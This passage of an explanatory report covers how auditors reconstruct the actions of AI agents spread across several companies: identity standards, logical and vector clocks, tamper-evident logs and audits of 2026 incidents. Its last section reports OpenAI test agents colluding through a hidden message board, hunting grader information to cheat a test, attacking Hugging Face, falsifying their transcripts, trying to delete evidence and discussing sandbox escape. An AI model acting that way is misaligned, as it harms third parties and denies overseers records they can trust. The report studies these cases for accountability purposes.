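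Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same run. They also did not calculate the scores for any deployed system. Instead, they used a program, Agent Audit, to scan the code of six open-source agent projects for security flaws. It found 617 flaws and rated 269 of them critical. Of the 617, 64 per cent were tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues argue that a system with such gaps is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. This is plausible, but the support for it is indirect, because software can have a security hole and still keep a good log. The scan covered no commercial products, and the six projects included research code such as the simulation Generative Agents.

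They also tested what an auditor can recover without logs. Their method adds a faint statistical signal to each agent's choice of words, which someone with the right key can detect later. In groups of four to six agents, it matched 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the agent that wrote it. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, the figure fell to between 21 and 25 per cent, against at most 4 per cent for other methods. This result is hard to interpret, because picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time, but the other methods' low scores suggest that the test was stricter than a simple guess. The method works only on text from models that add the signal. It could help show which agent wrote a misleading summary of the fares, but could not trace the Irish charge.

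All the tools in these studies came from the researchers' own group, and they acknowledge that they have not carried out a complete audit of any one system. They also list as an open problem how several parties, each with part of the trail as in the booking, could reach a joint verdict without anyone holding all of it.

### What an agent identifier ties together

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues described what overseers would need to know about agents and outlined possible ways to find out, including agent identifiers. They did not build a working audit system, as Nian and colleagues point out. Since then, engineers have turned to standards that companies already use to identify running software. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, who include engineers from OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta, apply these standards to agents in *AI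 Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026). An IETF working group had adopted their draft by September, so work on verifying agents' identities has official backing at the IETF that the audit design lacks.

Kühlewind and Birkholz build on the same standards. An agent's identifier is valid within one organisation's "trust domain", and a short-lived credential ties it to a cryptographic key that the agent's software generates and keeps. A label can mark the software as an AI agent, so that others can tell it from a program a person is operating. Information about the person or company the agent works for is in the access token or the audit context, not in the identifier.

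*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy of agents with different owners, run through contracts on a public blockchain. To register, an agent supplies a cryptographic identity, its type and the blockchain address of a human principal, and pays a deposit meant to discourage people from creating large numbers of fake agents. It also receives a reputation score. But the published registration code checks only that the principal's address is not blank, so someone still has to verify that a real person controls the address and agreed to answer for the agent.

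A company can issue the identifiers used inside it, but nobody has settled who should issue those used between companies. The IETF's *BOF Requests* page, which lists proposals for new sessions, includes one for a global agent registry and an approved session on how agents find one another. *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026) proposes decentralised identifiers that need no central issuer. According to the trade news site Forkast, three other schemes for finding or naming agents overlap. A decentralised scheme lets any agent easily prove that it holds a key, but a person or organisation must still vouch for the link between that key and someone a court could summon.

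If an agent is copied along with its key, both agents can act under one name, and the records will not show which of them made the charge. The records can distinguish the copies if each one generates its own key, but the issuer then has to register every copy and note where it came from. That could mean a great many registrations, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on one test in July 2026.

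Short-lived agents are hard to audit afterwards. A sub-agent may exist for only a few seconds while it looks up a fare, and its credential may expire within the hour. A month later, an auditor can make use of the agent's identifier only if the issuer has kept a record of which principal, model and instructions it belonged to, and whether the credential was valid at the time.

When an agent is anonymous, an auditor may be able to tell that the same key signed ten messages without learning whose key it was. An outsider reading the posts that agents signed during the Hugging Face attack would have been in this position.

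### What agents on the market disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, and suggests that most do not yet offer even a basic identifier. For 21 of them, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Only seven published the stable software names and network addresses that a website needs to recognise them. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, using residential or local network addresses.

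OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically. A website can check the signature against a public key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the signature doesn't identify the customer using the agent. In the booking, the American service could use such a signature to identify the company whose software was calling, but not to learn that a German employee had set a limit of €1,500.

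Internal records were patchy as well. Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions with visible reasoning, and six showed a summary of their reasoning without details of tool calls. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only warned users who reached a usage limit. For many business products, the researchers could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

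These figures describe public documentation, since Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. Some developers may disclose more in practice than they publish, and companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. The data are also a year old. Still, an auditor from another company usually starts from public documentation too, and can do little with an identification method that nobody has published.

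### The odds of a complete trail

Even good record-keeping at each company can add up to a poor trail. Suppose that a task passes through six organisations and that each has a probability of 0.8 of keeping a usable record linked to the previous step. If the probabilities are independent, the chance that all six do so is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

or about 26 per cent. The most likely result, at 39 per cent, is that exactly one record is missing. An auditor who starts from the original request will get through about three steps, on average, before reaching the first gap. For a 90 per cent chance of a complete trail, each organisation would have to succeed about 98.3 per cent of the time.

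Independence is a strong assumption, because several companies may keep their logs with the same cloud provider or work through the same travel platform. Almost all the agents in the Index ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and Staufer and colleagues warn that this creates single points of failure. If one provider changed how it reports its models' tool calls, logging software at several companies could break at the same time.

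The table shows what happens if each company still succeeds 80 per cent of the time but some failures have a common cause. In the middle row, a shared fault destroys all six records 10 per cent of the time. Otherwise, each company succeeds independently with probability 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89.

| Cause of failure | All six records usable | No record usable |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults only | 26% | 0.006% |
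| A shared fault 10% of the time, plus separate faults | 44% | 10% |
| A shared fault only | 80% | 20% |

Shared causes therefore improve the odds of a complete trail if each company's own success rate stays the same, because the failures fall on fewer tasks. They also make it much more likely that an auditor will have nothing at all, whereas separate faults almost always leave some fragments. If the shared fault comes on top of the companies' existing 20 per cent failure rate, the chance of a complete trail falls to 0.9 × 0.26, or about 24 per cent. In principle, six companies that each succeed 80 per cent of the time could produce a complete trail anywhere from 0 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on how their failures overlap.

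The 0.8 is an assumption, and a real figure would have to come from testing. Reid and colleagues recommend regularly picking completed tasks and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence and where someone could have stepped in. They would measure how accurate the reconstructions are, how long they take and how many handovers the reviewers miss. If several companies ran this test on the same tasks, they would also learn whether their records tend to fail on the same ones.

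### When a partner holds half the system

So far, the calculation has assumed that the auditor may read every record that exists. Ruan and Zhang consider what happens when the auditor may not. They treat a system as a network of services joined by links, where a link means, for example, that one service calls another or sends it data. They define inspectability as the share of links that a given principal can see:

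inspectability = visible links ÷ all links

In one example, a job uses 50 services with three links each, or 150 links in total. At five minutes per link, an auditor needs 12.5 hours to check them all. Four such jobs running at once would take the auditor 50 hours to check, although the agents might finish them in under two hours. More auditors or better software could solve this problem.

Now suppose that 25 of the services belong to a partner whose systems the auditor cannot enter. Inspectability falls to about 0.5, and extra effort by the auditor does not raise it. Only the partner's consent or a legal power to demand the records would help.

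The share of links an auditor can see depends on how the two halves of the network connect. If services mostly call others in the same company, about half the links lie inside the partner's systems, as Ruan and Zhang estimate. If the links ran at random between all 50 services, an auditor who could see every link with at least one end in their own company would see about three quarters of them. But the auditor would then see many calls going into the partner's systems without seeing what those calls set off, as the German company does in the booking.

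Ruan and Zhang propose that companies record every link on a public blockchain. This would bring inspectability back to 1 for the links, but not for what happens inside each service. They have tested the design only on a prototype with five agents and dozens of services. The design would also require companies to publish who works with whom, which Kühlewind and Birkholz want to let them conceal.

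## Putting events in order and proving that records are complete

An auditor who could read all four companies' records of the booking would still not have a single history of it. Each company dates its entries by its own clock, and the clocks differ. Messages take time to travel, so a company may act on outdated information. Nobody watches all four systems at once. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, in *Practical accountability for distributed systems*, treat this as usual when several organisations run parts of one system, and add that competitors may not want to share what they see.

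### Order without a shared clock

A typical quartz clock drifts by up to one part in a million, or just under a tenth of a second a day, and a badly set one can be minutes out. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, therefore defined the order of events without using the time of day. An event *a* "happened before" an event *b*, written *a* → *b*, in three cases:

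- *a* and *b* belong to the same process (here, the same agent) and *a* came first.
- *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is the receipt of that message.
- *a* happened before some other event that happened before *b*.

If neither *a* → *b* nor *b* → *a* holds, the two events are concurrent. They may have happened hours apart, but neither could have affected the other.

To number events in this order, each agent can keep a counter, which Lamport calls a logical clock. The agent raises its counter between any two of its events and sends the current value with every message. When an agent receives a message, it sets its own counter higher than the number in the message, without ever lowering it. As a result, if *a* → *b*, then *a* has the lower number. But a lower number does not prove that *a* → *b*, because concurrent events can also have different numbers.

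Vector clocks, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s, remove this ambiguity. Each agent keeps a list with one counter for every agent in the system:

1. At each event, an agent adds one to its own entry.
2. It sends the whole list with every message.
3. When it receives a message, it compares the two lists entry by entry and keeps the higher value each time, then adds one to its own entry for the receipt.

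Now *a* → *b* exactly when no entry in *a*'s list is higher than the matching entry in *b*'s, and at least one is lower.

### A charge that seems authorised

Suppose the Irish payment agent sends a receipt for the €1,900 straight to the German agent, which reacts by raising its spending limit from €1,500 to €2,000. The Irish company's clock is two minutes fast. The vector clocks list Germany first, then the United States, then Ireland.

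| Event | Local time | Logical clock | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| German agent sends the request | 10:00:00 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| American agent receives it | 10:00:01 | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| American agent sends the instruction to pay | 10:00:03 | 3 | (1, 2, 0) |
| Irish agent receives the instruction | 10:02:04 | 4 | (1, 2, 1) |
| Irish agent charges €1,900 and sends the receipt | 10:02:05 | 5 | (1, 2, 2) |
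| German agent receives the receipt | 10:00:06 | 6 | (2, 2, 2) |
| German agent raises its limit to €2,000 | 10:00:30 | 7 | (3, 2, 2) |

If an auditor sorts the entries by local time, the limit went up at 10:00:30 and the charge followed at 10:02:05, so the charge looks authorised. The vector clocks show that the charge came first. Each number in the charge's clock, (1, 2, 2), is less than or equal to its counterpart in the new limit's clock, (3, 2, 2), and the first is lower, so the charge could not have relied on the new limit. A careful auditor might also notice that, by local time, the German agent received the receipt two minutes before the Irish agent sent it, though this would be much harder to spot among seven million entries than among these seven.

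If the German agent had instead raised its limit straight after sending the request, that event would have the vector clock (2, 0, 0). Its first entry is higher than that of the charge, at (1, 2, 2), and its second is lower, so the two events are concurrent. From the logical clocks alone, 2 and 5, an auditor could wrongly conclude that one led to the other. The vectors don't show which came first in real time, but they do show that no information about the higher limit had reached the Irish agent by message.

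Vector clocks work only if every agent passes on its list honestly. The lists also grow with the network. With the basic form of vector clocks, a group the size of the one behind the Hugging Face attack would have to attach about 1,200 numbers to every message.

The counters also miss information sent outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend, who enters a second request on another. The second request can get the lower number because the system has no record of the call. The agents on DseWiki exchanged information through a similar outside channel, since a wiki page carries no counters.

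Lamport's remedy for such cases is to keep the real clocks close together. If no two clocks differ by more than *ε*, each drifts at a rate of at most *κ*, and no influence can travel from one agent to another in less than *μ*, a cause will always have an earlier timestamp than its effect as long as

*ε* ÷ (1 − *κ*) ≤ *μ*

If a message takes at least 40 milliseconds to cross the Atlantic, the clocks at each end must agree to within about 40 milliseconds for the timestamps to show that it was sent before it arrived. A phone call or a visit to a wiki usually takes more than a second, so the clocks can differ by much more. Companies whose agents use the open web therefore have good reason to keep accurate clocks as well as counters.

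### A snapshot of the whole system

An auditor may also need to know what state the system was in, such as who held permission to pay. Asking each company for its state at noon can give the wrong answer. Suppose the American agent passes a one-time permission to the Irish agent around noon. If the American company records its state just before sending and the Irish company just after receiving, the permission appears in both records. If the American company records just after sending and the Irish company just before receiving, it appears in neither.

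In 1985, Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots*, published a method that avoids both errors:

1. Any agent can start. It records its own state and then sends a special message, called a marker, on each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else there.
2. An agent that receives its first marker records its own state, records the channel that brought the marker as empty, and sends markers on all its own outgoing channels.
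3. For each of its other incoming channels, the agent records the messages that arrive after it recorded its own state and before that channel's marker. Those messages were in transit.

The combined picture may show a state that never existed, but the system could have passed through it on the way from its state at the start of the snapshot to its state at the end. That is enough to detect conditions that stay true once they become true, such as a deadlock in which each agent is waiting for another. Any deadlock in the snapshot still exists when the snapshot ends, and if the snapshot contains none, there was none when it began.

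Chandy and Lamport assume that channels deliver every message without error, in order and in finite time, and that every process records its state and hands it over. One company can defeat the method by not taking part. If the Singapore service ignores markers, the American agent waits forever for a marker in return and cannot complete its record of the channel from Singapore. If the American service refuses to take part, no marker from Germany reaches Singapore or Ireland. The others could stop waiting after an hour, but the missing company might be the one holding the permission. The method also does not check whether a company reports its state truthfully, and the companies have to run it while the agents are working, so an auditor who arrives the next morning is too late to start it.

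### Was the system ever in a given state?

If the logs contain vector clocks, an auditor can work out afterwards which combined states of the agents were possible, though there may be a great many. Four agents that each record 100 events and exchange no messages have 101⁴, or about 104 million, possible combined states, and ten such agents have about 10²⁰. Messages rule out some of these states, because an agent cannot receive a message before it is sent.

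*On Techniques and their Limitations for the Global Predicate Detection Problem* (Chase and Garg, 1995) proved that checking whether a distributed system could have entered a state with a given property is NP-complete. This means no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem remains NP-complete even if the agents never communicate.

Many questions an auditor would ask are much easier to answer. Chase and Garg found an efficient method for "linear" conditions. When a linear condition is false, the search can identify an agent that has to move on before the condition can become true. It can therefore step forward through that agent's log without trying alternatives. "The German limit was €1,500 while the Irish agent held an instruction to pay €1,900" is a linear condition because it joins facts about single agents with "and". Methods also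 exist for totals, such as whether several agents together ever exceeded a budget. Conditions that combine many "either–or" clauses can be hard to check, so it helps to break a broad suspicion into narrower questions.

Stoller, Unnikrishnan and Liu distinguish between a system that possibly passed through a state and one that definitely did. "Possibly" means that at least one order of events consistent with the records includes the state, and "definitely" means that every such order does. Only a finding of "definitely" would support an accusation.

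### Logs that reveal changes

So far, the auditor has had to trust that nobody edited the records. A tamper-evident log is built to reveal later changes or deletions. Most designs use a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short code called a hash. Nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash. The American service's log might begin like this, where H is the hash function:

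h₁ = H(starting value, "request received")
h₂ = H(h₁, "fare of €1,900 chosen")
h₃ = H(h₂, "instruction to pay sent")

If someone later changes €1,900 to €1,500, the entry no longer matches h₂. Replacing h₂ as well breaks the link to h₃.

However, a company that controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every hash from that entry on. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks and logs the decisions on agents' tool calls, can reveal such a rewrite only by comparison with a hash stored elsewhere. Detecting the removal of the latest entries also requires this comparison, because the shorter chain is still valid. The company therefore has to give its latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. A hash chain can still allow a company to erase personal data. aiAuthZ deletes the stored content after a set period but keeps its hash, so the chain can still be verified.

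To check one old entry in a plain chain, an auditor has to recalculate every hash from there to the next one that an outsider holds. A Merkle tree shortens this work. For a log with entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the company hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and finally hashes the two pair hashes together to get a single root:

root = H(H(H(*a*), H(*b*)), H(H(*c*), H(*d*)))

To prove that *c* is in the log, the company supplies *c*, the hash of *d* and the combined hash of *a* and *b*. The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with the root that an outsider holds. A log of four entries requires two supplied hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries therefore requires about 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The auditor does not have to read any of the other entries.

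*Right to History* (2026) applies Merkle trees to the actions of AI agents. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, already uses Merkle trees to protect the certificates that identify websites. The trees allow consistency proofs, which show that a newer version of a log extends an older one and has not replaced part of it. Without such proofs, a dishonest operator could keep a different version of its log for each partner company. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) groups agents' log entries into Merkle trees and anchors them on a blockchain, so that outsiders can check the entries without trusting the operator.

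### Witnesses from other organisations

A tamper-evident log is of little use if nobody inspects it. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system in which organisations that do not trust one another inspect each other's logs.

Each computer keeps a hash chain of the messages it sends and receives. Every message carries a signed statement of the sender's latest hash, and the receiver returns one of its own. Each side then has proof that the other logged the message, and neither can later remove it from its log without contradicting a statement it signed.

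The nodes pass these statements to a small group of other nodes, called witnesses. The witnesses request a node's log, check that it forms a single chain that fits all the statements, and run the logged inputs through a reference copy of the node's software. If the copy produces a different output, the witnesses have evidence of a fault that any other node can verify. A node that fails to answer is only "suspected" until it answers, since its network may be slow. If the four companies in the booking adopted PeerReview, the German company could act as a witness for the American one.

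The system never exposes a node that has behaved correctly. It eventually catches any fault that affects a correct node, or at least catches an accomplice, provided that the node or one of its witnesses is honest. But Haeberlen and colleagues list several things that it cannot detect:

- **False information from outside.** A weather station can report a light breeze as a gale, and the Singapore service could misstate an airline's fare.
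- **Collusion that no honest node observes.** The American and Irish services could agree on something between themselves and both leave it out of their logs.
- **Conduct that follows the rules but defeats their purpose.** If the American agent's rules let it choose any fare, choosing the worst one is no fault.

PeerReview is also difficult to apply to AI agents because it requires software that always produces the same output from the same input, and language models often do not. A witness could treat the model's outputs as given and rerun only the surrounding software. That would reveal a program that made a payment its own checks had refused, but not a bad decision by the model. Haeberlen and colleagues also suggest that auditors could check the log against written rules instead of rerunning the software. This would suit agents better, since a rule such as "never charge more than the limit"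 is easy to check without the model. Both methods require the witness to read its partner's log, and a travel service may not want a customer to do that.

### What record-keeping costs

Several systems built for AI agents in 2026 keep tamper-evident logs, and their tests suggest that this takes little computing time. *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 hash-chained events a second on one processor core, or one every 22 microseconds. That is 93 times as long as it takes to add an item to an ordinary list, but far less than the tens to hundreds of milliseconds that a typical step in an AI workflow takes.

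In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated eight organisations whose agents identified themselves with signed certificates. Their software checked each request, compared the agent's model, tools and instructions with an approved version, applied rules to each tool call and wrote a signed, hash-chained log. The log can also flag conduct that the rules allow. For example, a request that reads private data from two offices may be normal work or an attempt to build a profile of someone, so the system leaves it for a human to review.

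| System | What the test timed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | Recording one hash-chained event | About 22 microseconds |
| ATI | All the checks on one request, including the log entry | About 174 microseconds |
| Aegis, by Nian and colleagues | Checking a tool call and writing a signed record | 8.3 milliseconds (median) |

The tests covered different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. None of the figures includes the overhead of working with another organisation. In ATI, all eight organisations ran inside one program and wrote to one shared log, which companies in different countries do not have.

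PeerReview is a better guide to that overhead, although its figures come from 2007 hardware. Signing and checking messages added about 1.5 milliseconds to each call to a file server. With two witnesses per server, each server could handle only a third as many requests, because it also had to rerun the work of two others. In an email system with five witnesses per node, network traffic rose from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. In its strictest form, PeerReview is practical for hundreds of nodes, or far more if the organisations accept a small chance of missing a fault.

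### Unaltered, true and complete

A record can mislead an auditor because someone changed it later, because it was false when written, or because it leaves something out. Cryptography protects well only against later changes.

| Property | Question about the Irish log | What cryptography secures | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Has anyone changed the entry for the charge? | Changes become detectable | An outsider who holds a recent hash |
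| True when written | Did the agent really charge €1,900? | Only that the holder of a certain key signed the entry | Another source, such as the card statement |
| Complete | Did the agent make other charges? | Only that nobody has removed entries covered by an outsider's hash | An independent record of every charge |

When two companies sign for the same message, each confirms part of the other's account, but both signatures remain valid even if the message is untrue. A hash chain would also have preserved the false outputs that OpenAI's agents inserted into their records. ATI can compare an agent's current setup with the approved one, but it relies on a report from the computer that runs the agent, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised computer could falsify that report. Kühlewind and Birkholz separate the audit store from the agent because an agent's own records cannot by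 themselves stop it from later denying what it did.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that signatures cannot make up for a missing independent record. Suppose an agent sends two emails with permission and logs both. If it also sends a third without permission and does not log it, the log is identical and every signature and hash is still valid. No test that reads only this log can therefore establish that all the agent's emails had permission. The proof assumes that the agent never invents entries, so real agents may be even harder to check.

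Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues that had a similar result. Dai's team introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* accepts this limit and excludes completeness from its goals.

Proving a breach takes less evidence than proving compliance. A single unapproved email disproves the claim that a person approved every email, provided that the log of approvals is complete. Confirming the claim requires a record of every email that the agent does not write, such as the log of a mail gateway that all emails must pass through. In an example that Zhao and colleagues constructed, an agent's signed log passes every check and contains three emails, but the gateway recorded four. The auditor knows that the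 agent's log lacks one of the emails, but not whether the agent sent it, because a person could have used the same account.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that organisations name such a second record-keeper for every kind of action that matters and routinely compare the two records. In the booking, the card issuer can fill this role for the charge, and the Singapore service can fill it for the fare query. The American agent's choice among the fares has no obvious second record-keeper, but if the agent used a model on another company's servers, that company may have kept the model's input and output.

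## How the 2026 incidents were investigated

Nobody had planned for an audit of OpenAI's runaway agents, so the inquiries into their actions test how much an auditor can recover from whatever records survive. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI with the agents' records. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, reconstructed it. The independent researchers who found the messages on DseWiki had only publicly available web content.

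### The terms of the OpenAI inquiry

OpenAI and METR agreed the terms on 29 July 2026, and the three investigators started work that evening. They had seven questions to answer:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend them for release?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
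6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the design of the ExploitGym test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, and the investigators' answer was largely yes. The test designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be broken into in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task tends to look for ways to cheat.

The agreement covered 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The investigators also could not examine whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. This gap mattered because OpenAI had already acknowledged compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges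 independent root-cause investigations*.

### Three visits and a growing set of records

The investigators were originally due to spend two days on site. During this first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions step by step, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators received the full contents of the message board late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

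On the second visit, the investigators checked how much of the agents' activity was missing from their transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, but could match only three of those 15 to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI searched in more detail and matched six. It then repeated the check on about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

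For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI selected the 1,196 transcripts of ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that contained the address of the main message board. Together with the earlier set, which partly overlapped, this made about 1,300 transcripts. The first selection had depended on OpenAI already knowing what an intrusion looked like. The new rule was an improvement because anyone can work out what it excludes, such as an agent that joined the attack without using the board.

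The additional records changed the findings as well as making them more precise. On the third visit, after the inquiry had been scheduled to end, the investigators discovered that agents had put false entries into their transcripts. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had read as a phase of some project, was the name of an agent, usually the board's main coordinator.

### Tracing messages to their authors

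The board occupied part of the storage of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI's copy of that part held about 20 million files and directories, of which around 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz". The agents apparently chose this prefix because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put messages at the top. Most of the 1.2 million were fragments of larger files. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. They and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

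To measure how complete the final set of transcripts was, the investigators drew another 100 messages at random, excluding files. An AI agent then searched every transcript for the step that had written each message. It found the exact step for 93 messages and only the likely author for six more. It could not find an author for the last one.

Most of those six messages were sent during parts of the run that were missing from the transcripts. Some transcripts stopped early. In other cases the agent's container, the closed environment in which it ran, had reset to an earlier state, erasing both the recent record and the agent's own memory. One agent noted in its reasoning that the board held messages it had written but did not remember sending.

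METR concludes from this test that the agents in its transcripts produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90 per cent of that activity. An auditor can therefore identify nearly all the participants and still have no record of the step that would explain what one of them did.

A sample of 100 leaves some room for error. If the known agents had written only 95 per cent of the messages, about 4 per cent of such samples would still contain 99 or more of theirs. The 93 exact matches are compatible with a true figure of about 86 to 97 per cent. The investigators also estimated that the resets had erased 3 to 4 per cent of the activity, based on how long the resets lasted. This fits the first result.

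### Estimating when each step happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for the steps in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times in the time available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent learned the time, for example by asking its computer for the date or by receiving a dated reply from a website. They then spaced the steps evenly in time between each pair of these moments. If step 100 took place at 10:00 and step 160 at 10:30, they would place step 120 at 10:10.

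They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours out. The known times tend to cluster, so the trials mostly covered stretches where estimating was easy. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 steps, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

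Errors of this size hardly affect an hourly chart of activity, but they can reverse the apparent order of two events a minute apart. The investigators could not be sure which agent had first falsified an entry, and one apparent case was dated before the board was founded, which they attributed to a mistake in their data. The order is more certain where one agent read another's message. The investigators matched many such pairs, though mainly to work out what the messages were about.

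### Gaps that remained

The sample of 100 messages came from the main board, so it could not measure what agents said elsewhere. Some agents used other parts of the package service, where another board had started five hours earlier. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the messages that agents sent through the service, a figure that METR considers plausible but did not check carefully. Agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. The transcripts suggest that communication outside the main board was a small minority of the traffic.

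The board may have changed before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the machines that ran the service. The investigators found several failed attempts to delete messages and no successful ones, but they had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. A tamper-evident log of changes to the service, with its latest hash stored out of the agents' reach, would have helped to establish whether the board had changed.

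The investigators found false entries in 7 per cent of transcripts. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because their search missed several cases, including one by the agent that founded the board.

The investigators also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the attackers. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but could not rerun it in the same situation and change one condition at a time to see what made it attack.

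### AI agents as analysts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed other agents. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free and raised the processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

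The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators checked samples by hand, but short extracts were hard to understand out of context. They ran 12 searches across all the transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the searches.

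GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR did not notice the model lying about the transcripts, but doubts that it would have caught every lie. Repeating part of the analysis with an unrelated model would have been a useful check. If OpenAI did not want to send its transcripts to a competitor, it could have run an openly available model on its own computers.

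### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes how the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, which also kept the stolen credentials on the company's own machines. OpenAI's investigators ran into the same kind of filter, but OpenAI turned it off for them, which the victim of an attack can't count on a model's provider to do.

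Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, and the security specialist Bruce Schneier quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which Hugging Face sorted into some 6,280 clusters. Most of the evidence came from a rented environment at another cloud company, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. While fighting off the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from there, decoded most of the encrypted contents and matched the actions to its own records. Without these logs, Hugging Face would have had a much less complete account of what the agents tried.

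According to Hugging Face, the few actions that worked were hidden among thousands that failed. The company could still establish that the agents got in through two flaws in how it processed datasets. It also found that they reached five customer datasets, which appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. The inquiry inside OpenAI did not cover the extent of the damage, so the account of it here depends on the two companies involved.

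Hugging Face was less able to tell who had acted and why. The timeline describes a single autonomous agent driven by several models, whereas the transcripts showed about 700 agents. Hugging Face also inferred that the aim was to steal the test's solutions, a reasonable guess from the datasets the agents opened, but the agents' reasoning showed that most wanted information about the grader.

### Finding the wiki from outside

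After the attack on Hugging Face, the Nightingale collective, the four researchers who would uncover the wiki network, looked for other traces of AI agents on the web. According to their account, which Willison quotes, they wanted software that accepts edits through GET requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page. Some old software does, so an agent limited to GET requests may be able to make edits even if a company assumes it can only read. The researchers asked the AI model Kimi K3 for categories of such software, and its list included early wikis. When they asked for examples, UseModWiki was the second wiki listed. DseWiki appears to run on a version of UseModWiki.

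Investigators used the wiki's public history to work out what the agents had posted and when. They also published their data, which Willison converted into a searchable database, so anyone can check their counts. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with the 1,300 transcripts.

Others extended the search. *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents*, from the security company Zenity Labs, reports about 1,000 more messages on four other services. The first reconstruction was therefore incomplete, and nobody can calculate how much it missed. OpenAI's investigators could draw a random sample from a known set of messages, but no one has a list of all the sites where agents may have posted.

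The wiki researchers also had no access to the agents' reasoning or to their activity off the site, so they based their conclusions entirely on the posts, as *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* notes.

### Who could identify the agents' operator

| Inquiry | Main records | What it could establish best | Who ran the agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, inside OpenAI | Transcripts and the message board | Which agent wrote what, and the reasons it gave | Known from the start |
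| Hugging Face | Logs from the agents' outside base, matched with its own | The way in and the data reached | Unknown until OpenAI made contact |
| Wiki researchers | Public edits | What the agents posted and when, in a form others can check | A well-supported guess, which OpenAI later confirmed |

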